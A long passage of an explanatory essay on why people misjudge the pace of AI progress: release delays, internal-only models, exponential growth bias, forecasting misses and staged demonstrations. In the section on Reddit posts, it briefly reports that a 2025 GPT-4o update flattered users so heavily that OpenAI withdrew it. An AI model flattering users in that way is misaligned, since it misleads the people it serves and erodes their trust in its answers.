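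Programmers reached such a point at the end of 2025 with coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files, run code and fix its own mistakes. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had been available since February 2025, but in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls having to correct it too often for it to speed up his work. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In an earlier talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison called both models incremental improvements, but said they crossed "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". A large jump in general capability probably doesn't explain the change, because no record-setting model of this period was more than about two months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

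Even then, many programmers noticed only when they had time to experiment over the December holidays. One programmer whom Willison quoted in February 2026 said that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December. The writer Paul Ford, whom Willison also quoted that month, estimated that when his prompts worked out, he could do hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software work in his evenings and weekends on a $200-a-month plan. The $200 doesn't include his own hours, but even if the saving were much smaller, the tool would have been far cheaper than hiring a team.

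### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a post as "an early demo of what's possible" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). More than a million people tried it within five days.

Most of the technology behind ChatGPT predated its release. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had been selling developers access to its successors, the GPT-3.5 models, through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model. Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks.

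OpenAI had changed the model's training and packaging. It trained the model on people's preferences between responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback that it had already used on InstructGPT, released to developers in January 2022. For ChatGPT, it added conversations to the training data and taught the model to ask a question when a request was unclear. Users no longer had to word a request cleverly, because they could see what was wrong with the answer and ask again.

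Asking again makes a mediocre success rate much more tolerable. If each attempt has an independent 40 percent chance of producing an acceptable answer, the chance of getting at least one in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Retrying also took users time but no money, because OpenAI paid for the computing, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" per interaction, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023).

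OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that early testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI set it aside to build chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the data to train them, and went back to ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, remembered the private test more fondly, telling Heaven that it had given the team some confidence. But they all described the scale of the response as a surprise, and Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. These are recollections from people with a product to promote, but such people have little reason to play down how much their model had improved, which makes that part of their account more believable.

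ChatGPT's training mattered too, though, not just its new interface. What counts as a capability depends on the stated conditions. If an ordinary person types the request, which is a reasonable condition, ChatGPT could very likely do more than the models before it. Fedus said the conversational data had a big positive effect. Leike said the model wasn't fundamentally more capable, but he also called the change "amazing progress". Standard benchmarks could easily miss this improvement, because researchers write the questions carefully and usually don't let the model ask what they meant.

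InstructGPT had much of the same training as ChatGPT ten months earlier, but remained a tool for developers. OpenAI's rules discouraged open-ended chatbots for much of that time, which may be one reason nobody else launched a similar product first. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman attributed ChatGPT's popularity to usability, by which he meant both the human-feedback training and the interface. Nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects, such as giving one group of new users InstructGPT in a free chat window and another group ChatGPT. The training made the model more capable for ordinary users, but how much of ChatGPT's popularity it explains is unknown.

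### Stable Diffusion and its free weights

Three months before ChatGPT, image generation reached a wide public when the developers of Stable Diffusion gave away its weights, the file of adjustable numbers that training produces. Anyone with this file and a good graphics card could run the model at home, without a waiting list or a charge per picture. Once someone owned the hardware, a hundred failed attempts took only a little electricity and time, so a low success rate mattered much less than it would have at $1 a try.

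Google's Imagen and Parti had the best scores that spring but less effect on what people could do, because Google did not release them. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 about five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, possibly in response.

Free weights also let outsiders change the model, as the makers of Riffusion did when they retrained Stable Diffusion to generate music. They couldn't have done this with DALL-E 2, because OpenAI kept its weights private. Stable Diffusion may even have helped get ChatGPT released sooner. A Forbes report that Willison quotes lists excitement around tools like Stable Diffusion among the reasons OpenAI released the chatbot it had shelved that November.

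The owner of a closed system, or a government, can also withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the US government forced it offline three days later. Users didn't get it back until 1 July. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, which is convenient for users but a serious problem if the model turns out to be dangerous. But the public usually has to wait longer for an equally good free model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one of the newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models in December 2026.

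### Months inside the laboratory

Release lag is the time between a laboratory developing a capability and the public being able to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI then tested and adjusted the model before releasing it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later.

When ChatGPT amazed the public in November 2022, OpenAI had already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, for about three months. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored in the lowest 10 percent of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10 percent. Someone who followed only the chatbot saw that improvement happen in the fifteen weeks between the two releases, which is a poor measure of how long OpenAI took to get from one model to the other.

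*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how leading developers still use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have followed this pattern, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

Sometimes the public hears about a model's results before it can use the model. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it didn't plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous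 for general release and shared it with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The public got Fable 5, a version with safeguards, in June.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates the gap from a chart by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees were on average about 5 points ahead of Anthropic's public models on a capability index. The record on Epoch AI's index rises about 14 points a year. If points on the two indexes are comparable, the gap was 5/14 of a year, or a little over four months. The estimate relies on Brinton's reading of METR's chart, and the two scales may differ.

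A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to build its next products. Before the model Astra's general release, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in a post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). He said that productivity had risen so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. He was also advertising the model, and he gave no measurements. But if he is right, a long delay before one model's release can shorten the wait for the products that follow.

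Companies may never release some models. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and 20 percent expected a public release. One researcher thought companies would use such a model to train cheaper ones and sell those instead. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies doubt their newest models can be released safely.

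### One model, several release dates

When the public notices also depends on where people live. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the European Union later than they reached the United States, or not at all. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent for the European Union and 15 percent for the United Kingdom.

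Claude 3 Opus was the best model in the world by Epoch AI's index when Anthropic released it. European developers could use it through the API on the same day as Americans, but people in the EU waited 71 days for the web version. A programmer in Berlin and a neighbour who used only the website would therefore have given different dates for the same advance.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and missing releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It relied on public sources, so it may have missed commercial reasons that companies did not disclose. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. During those months, however, companies offered several models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations, so access to those models could depend more on a person's employer than on their country.

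### How releases set the size of the step

A constant lag doesn't make progress look more sudden. If every model came out exactly six months after it was finished, the public would see the same curve as the laboratory, six months late. The step gets larger when a company releases nothing for a long time and then releases its newest model:

*size of the public step ≈ rate of progress × time between releases*

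If a company's models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and it releases the latest one every three months, the public sees steps of about 3.5 points. If the company holds everything back for a year, the public sees a single jump of 14 points, even though the models improved at the same rate. Safety testing, a shortage of computing power or a government order can therefore make steady progress look like a breakthrough by delaying a release.

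Releases in 2026 have been frequent. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, followed by Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2, which was in use by November. Willison, who uses these models every day, couldn't decide in late November whether Fable 5.2 was a turning point or "just another incremental improvement". He probably could have told if the releases had been a year apart.

Frequent releases don't remove the usefulness threshold. Suppose the 250-fold fall in the cost of a picture took a year and the company could buy a new version every quarter. Each version would cut the cost about fourfold, from $50 to $12.60, then to $3.20, $0.80 and $0.20. The first new version would already be cheaper than the illustrator's $20. The company would still switch on a particular day, but it would save $7.40 a picture at first instead of $19.80.

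Different tasks also have different thresholds. Willison counts three turning points between November 2025 and October 2026: reliable coding agents, models that keep working on a problem until they solve it, and models that can build good 3D scenes and games. In August, Fable 5 made him a game that looked right but played badly. In the autumn, Opus 5.5 spent twelve hours testing and rebalancing another of his games, and he found the result deeply entertaining. These are one enthusiast's impressions, but they show how steady progress can produce a series of surprises. Because people use AI for different tasks, a game designer and an accountant may be surprised months apart.

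Some writers want to limit the lag by law. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research. Either rule would let outsiders see progress sooner and in smaller steps. But both are hard to apply to a model like Mythos, which Anthropic held back because it thought public access would be dangerous.

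### What attention did after ChatGPT

Press coverage shows that public attention can rise much faster than AI capability. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase, but its own averages don't support that figure. Google searches surged at the same time, although by Schulman's account standard benchmarks had barely moved.

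Coverage was already growing before ChatGPT. Earlier studies found a large rise starting around 2014 to 2016, and image generators were attracting attention in the summer of 2022. GPT-4 also came out during the second six months, so ChatGPT wasn't the only news in that period. At most of the sites, 50 to 75 percent of the later articles about AI mentioned ChatGPT, so a good deal of the new coverage was about something else. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise, but probably not by enough to account for most of it.

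User numbers from those months are less certain than they look. Many reports said ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months. Willison traced that figure to a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. He thought a news report of more than 30 million users was more reliable, because it was based on two people who knew the figures. Either number is very large for a product that its makers had considered shelving.

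Later, attention to ChatGPT no longer rose with its use. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum that opened the day after the launch. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61 percent in January 2023 to 26 percent in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. Posts about uses such as programming became rarer even as the number of users kept growing. People post about what seems new to them, and ChatGPT had become ordinary. Reddit users tend to be younger than the public and are more often male, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone else.

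Posts on the same forum show a change that the public noticed late. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for mental health support started becoming more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues calculate that their monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024. The public did not widely discuss GPT-4o's behaviour until April 2025, when an update made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update.

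## Why people misjudge the speed of AI progress

AI progress has also surprised professional forecasters and people who follow the research closely, so delayed releases can't explain all of the surprise. Another reason is that people tend to extend exponential trends in a straight line. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially and rises from one eighth to 1 in a year. A year later it reaches 8, but someone who draws a straight line through the first two points expects about 1.9. The line would take another seven years to reach 8 ((8 − 1.875) ÷ 0.875), so the quantity seems seven years ahead of the trend, even though it has multiplied by eight each year. After one more year, the quantity is 64 and the line gives 2.75.

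### Experiments on exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a rising series and asked them to guess a later one by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of the guesses were less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it.

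Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), give an example of such a series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The correct prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Leaving out a small correction, people's guesses roughly fit the formula

*guess = last value × e^(β × b × years ahead)*

where *b* is the true growth exponent and *β* is the share of it that people take into account. Someone with a *β* of 1 would be right. For most people *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In this series *b* is 1, so a typical person would guess about 400 from the numbers and about 180 from the graph.

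Later experiments have found the same bias as the 1975 study, which Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for trusting. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students how many cases of a disease there would be after 30 days if it started with 974 and grew by 26 percent a day. The answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000, less than twice the roughly 8,600 that linear growth would give. Another group of students got the same problem with the growth described as doubling every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, which was still far too low but 17 times the first group's.

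Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. The experiment took place in March 2020, when the news was full of reports about exponential growth, and more than 80 percent of the students in each group thought that most of the others would guess too low.

Presentation makes more difference. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did much better with falling series, such as the land available per person instead of the size of the population. The median *β* rose to between 0.5 and 0.7, and about a quarter of the students got the predictions right. The falling cost of a usable picture is a series of this kind. A logarithmic scale, on which each doubling has the same height, also helped the 122 people tested in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that longer series did not help. In an experiment by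 Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.

People also misremember exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if cases had risen along a straight line. If people remember AI the same way, they will think older systems were better than they were and underestimate how much of the progress is recent.

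O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suspect that society is making this mistake about AI. They estimate that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would be nearly 11 times as long after two years. If it instead grew each year by the same amount as in the past year, it would be only 2.4 times as long.

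But exponential growth bias can't explain every error about AI, because many measures of AI don't grow exponentially. A test score can't exceed 100 percent, and the record on Epoch AI's index of general capability rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so it is sensible to extend it with a straight line. Professional forecasters can also use a calculator to work out exponential growth, which the students couldn't do.

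### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, of which the best model at the time solved 6.9 percent. The forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022 and would not pass 50 percent until 2025. The actual best score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

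This was partly bad luck, because the result came out on the day of the deadline. MATH is also a threshold score, which can rise steeply after a long flat stretch. But the forecasters had given probabilities for a range of scores, and they considered a score as high as 50.3 percent very unlikely. The contest website limited how wide some of these ranges could be, so Steinhardt also looked at a forecast without that limit. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 percent, even with four more years to reach it.

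Steinhardt himself had thought the contest forecasts for MATH were too optimistic. He then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell well within his range, apparently because he had learned from the earlier miss. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

A larger contest produced similar errors. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 people, including experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across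 this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

An event with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happens, so one miss proves little. Four misses are stronger evidence, but less than four times as strong, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong. All four depended on language models, and three depended partly or wholly on mathematics or exam-style reasoning.

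Forecasters can also expect exponential growth but get its rate wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the testing group METR, predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Length here means how long a task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could handle tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up.

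In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the old trend would have given about 6.5 hours by then, so the estimate alone doesn't show that progress had sped up. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and that AI agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

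### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also expected too much. Promises of driverless cars are the best-known example. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a more careful forecast, described in detail how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027, and included numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

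One of the worst forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI can repair real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey whose respondents also overestimated AI's performance on this test, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

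The table compares forecasts from Steinhardt's contest, *AI 2027*, the survey that Epoch AI reviews, and the Forecasting Research Institute's contest. The figures for hydrogen and carbon capture are the superforecasters' median predictions.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result | Forecast of progress was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | Too low |
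| Recognising images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Cost of a kilogram of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 | $7.50 | Too high |
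| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too high |

### A general bias, or the choice of questions?

People sometimes overestimate technological progress, as the table shows. The superforecasters who thought an olympiad gold so unlikely overestimated carbon capture 32-fold, and the experts overestimated it 60-fold. Forecasters have also overestimated progress in some AI skills. In Steinhardt's contest, models improved more slowly than expected at resisting altered images, but faster than expected in mathematics.

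The choice of benchmarks probably partly explains why people expected too little progress on MATH and too much on SWE-bench. People like to ask about new, difficult tests on which models still do badly, and these tests attract researchers looking for quick gains. A commenter on Steinhardt's post mentions LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its introduction. A forecaster who had seen only the first score would have had little to extrapolate from. Near the top of a test, further gains are harder because models have already solved most of the easier questions. The SWE-bench score was already 72 percent when *AI 2027* made its forecast. A handful of benchmarks isn't enough to establish this explanation, though.

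The choice of benchmarks can't explain the revenue forecasts, though. Revenue has no ceiling at 100 percent and had been growing roughly exponentially, so we would expect people to underestimate it, based on the psychology experiments. The olympiad has been running since 1959, so it isn't a new benchmark either, and people had wondered for years when a machine would win.

Changes in forecasts can also show whether people misjudge the speed of AI progress. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If the forecast moves earlier year after year, it was probably too late to begin with. O'Neill and colleagues report that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. This looks like a persistent underestimate of progress, but some of the change may come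 from new people joining the site. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) therefore follows individuals. Several researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025, and at least two moved them earlier again in 2026, so these researchers weren't consistently erring in one direction.

Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's contest, neither superforecasters nor experts did better individually than a program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited both programs. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend program.

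### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts "haven't changed much", but less than three months later those forecasts had changed a great deal.

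Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to help from AI. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

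These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group's simpler methods, some of which don't use METR's figure, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who moved their dates earlier after the same report. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reacting to the same news.

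Other forecasters expect much slower change. In a survey from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median predictions of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Respondents answered before METR's report, but half a year of news doesn't easily explain a gap of twenty years.

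The same survey offers weak evidence of exponential growth bias. At the time, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The median member of the public expected this to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later, and 8 hours by 2037. But if AI kept gaining 1.5 hours every eight months, it would reach 8 hours in early 2029, so the public's forecast was slower than even linear growth. The experts' forecast of 2030 was also slower than linear growth based on their own 2026 answer, which would reach 8 hours in about mid-2028. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 matched linear growth. None of the three groups' answers continued the exponential growth that they expected in 2026. This evidence is weak because the groups may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and the medians for the two questions can come from different people.

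In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and US adults much the same questions and found a similar disagreement about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Yet the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, which covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees.

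AI company staff and the public disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve from here. Staff may know something the public doesn't, since they use newer models and get more out of them. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff but only 26 percent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, and staff have a financial interest in being right. The survey can't show which group is closer to the truth.

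### Changing what counts as impressive

People also lose track of progress by changing their standards. Chess was once a common example of a task that required real thought. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people decided that chess needed only fast calculation. This habit of dismissing a task once a machine can do it is called the AI effect.

The AI effect can make steady progress invisible. Suppose we could rate tasks by difficulty, and an AI system improved by 10 points a year for four years, from 20 to 60. At the start and after each year, a sceptical accountant tests it on a task 5 points beyond its ability. It fails all five tests, at 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 points, so she concludes that nothing has changed. If her own job is rated at 58 points, the system becomes able to do it in the fourth year, which seems sudden to her. If she had repeated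 the first task every year, she would have seen the system pass it after one year.

Changing a standard can be reasonable. Many people cared about chess because they assumed that a machine good at it would also be good at other kinds of reasoning. Deep Blue wasn't, so they were right to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But people who dismiss chess afterwards also tend to forget that chess programs had been improving steadily for decades.

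When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark in 2021, at least one person called it pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. A few years later, a model that solved only half of them would be far out of date.

In science, people can also misjudge AI progress by waiting for a famous breakthrough. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a research area but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, proofs and draft papers than the two researchers could review. Most of this work was the ordinary, incremental research that fills journals and rarely makes the news. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, though much of the work was still unchecked. Some of the results came from a model that had been public for almost two months, and the researchers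 concluded that models "could already do this work before we noticed".

Gusev and Bernal Neira treat a failure as evidence about one model on one date. They suggest recording the model and the date, then repeating the same test when new models come out.

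## How demonstrations and promises come to overstate what AI can do

A success, like a failure, is evidence about one system on one date under particular conditions. A company that announces a success has usually chosen those conditions, and viewers tend to assume more than they saw. Someone who watches a robot pour a drink at a party will probably assume that the robot usually succeeds, that nobody is helping it, and that it could do the same in an ordinary kitchen. A company can encourage these assumptions when it picks the example, films it, operates the machine, describes the result or promises what will come next.

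### Picking the best of many attempts

Selection means showing the best of many outputs without saying how many the system made. Suppose a song generator has a chance *p* of making a good song on each try. Its chance of failing once is 1 − *p*, so if the tries are independent, its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In all other cases there is something good to show:

*chance of at least one good output = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

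If 5 percent of a music generator's songs are good, a developer who makes 32 has an 81 percent chance of getting at least one good one. A listener who hears only that song can't tell this generator from one that nearly always succeeds.

| Chance that one output is good | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 40% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | almost 100% |
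| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With 512 tries, a generator that succeeds 1 percent of the time looks about as good as one that succeeds 20 percent of the time. But a customer would need 100 tries on average to get a good song from the first and five from the second. The formula overstates the chance of success when failures have a common cause. Parti's failures at counting two kinds of object had a common cause, so making more pictures would not have helped much.

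When OpenAI compared DALL-E with earlier systems, it chose each DALL-E picture from 512 attempts. Ramesh and colleagues disclosed this beside the pictures, adding that CLIP had ranked the attempts and that nobody had picked the captions or samples by hand. Readers can therefore allow for the selection. If only one picture in 200 had been good, a batch of 512 would still have contained at least one good picture 92 percent of the time, though CLIP would have had to find it. Raters thought DALL-E's picture fitted the caption better than a rival's 93 percent of the time, but that result also reflects the ranking, because CLIP had chosen DALL-E's pictures for how well they fitted their captions.

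OpenAI had gone further with Jukebox by publishing unselected samples. Anyone can listen to 60 of them chosen at random, and if three are good, the share of good samples, *p*, is probably around 5 percent.

### Staging and editing

In December 2023, Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person draw a duck and comment aloud as the picture took shape. Bloomberg soon reported that Google had made the video from still frames and typed prompts (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

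Google had explained some of this itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), published the day its chief executive shared the video. The article described the prompts behind several scenes. When Gemini was shown photographs of a hand one at a time, it described an open hand, a person knocking on a door and a sign for the number two. It recognized rock, paper, scissors when it was given all three photographs together and a hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt numbered the cups and gave two example swaps, stating where the ball was after each. Gemini then followed a third swap correctly. Chen admitted that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

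These capabilities were real but much narrower than the video implied. Someone at Google had already picked out the few frames that mattered, whereas a minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, replied that the video was "completely real", with real prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts of it. A note under the video on YouTube also mentioned shorter answers and reduced delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Neither Hsiao's reply nor the note mentioned that Gemini had not been listening to a voice or watching live video. Viewers could hardly check this themselves, because the most capable version of Gemini was not due until the following year.

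An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry but didn't rule on whether the video was misleading. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), Google agreed to remove the video from search results but kept it available beside Chen's explanation. By 2025, Google's phone app could discuss live video from a user's camera, so the product developed roughly as the demonstration had suggested.

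Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 made a stronger claim. It opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". In 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, explained under oath how the company had made the video. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report, Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, and drivers had taken over during test runs. A car also crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show that it could park itself.

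Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016. That is a legitimate reason to make a video, but viewers had no way of knowing that this was its purpose. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". He and Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

The film may well show a car completing the route without help, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before or how much preparation the route needed. A customer on an unmapped street would care about both.

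### Help from people the audience can't see

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Employees remotely oversaw many of these interactions and controlled some of the robots' actions, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). The robots did walk by themselves. One source said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software.

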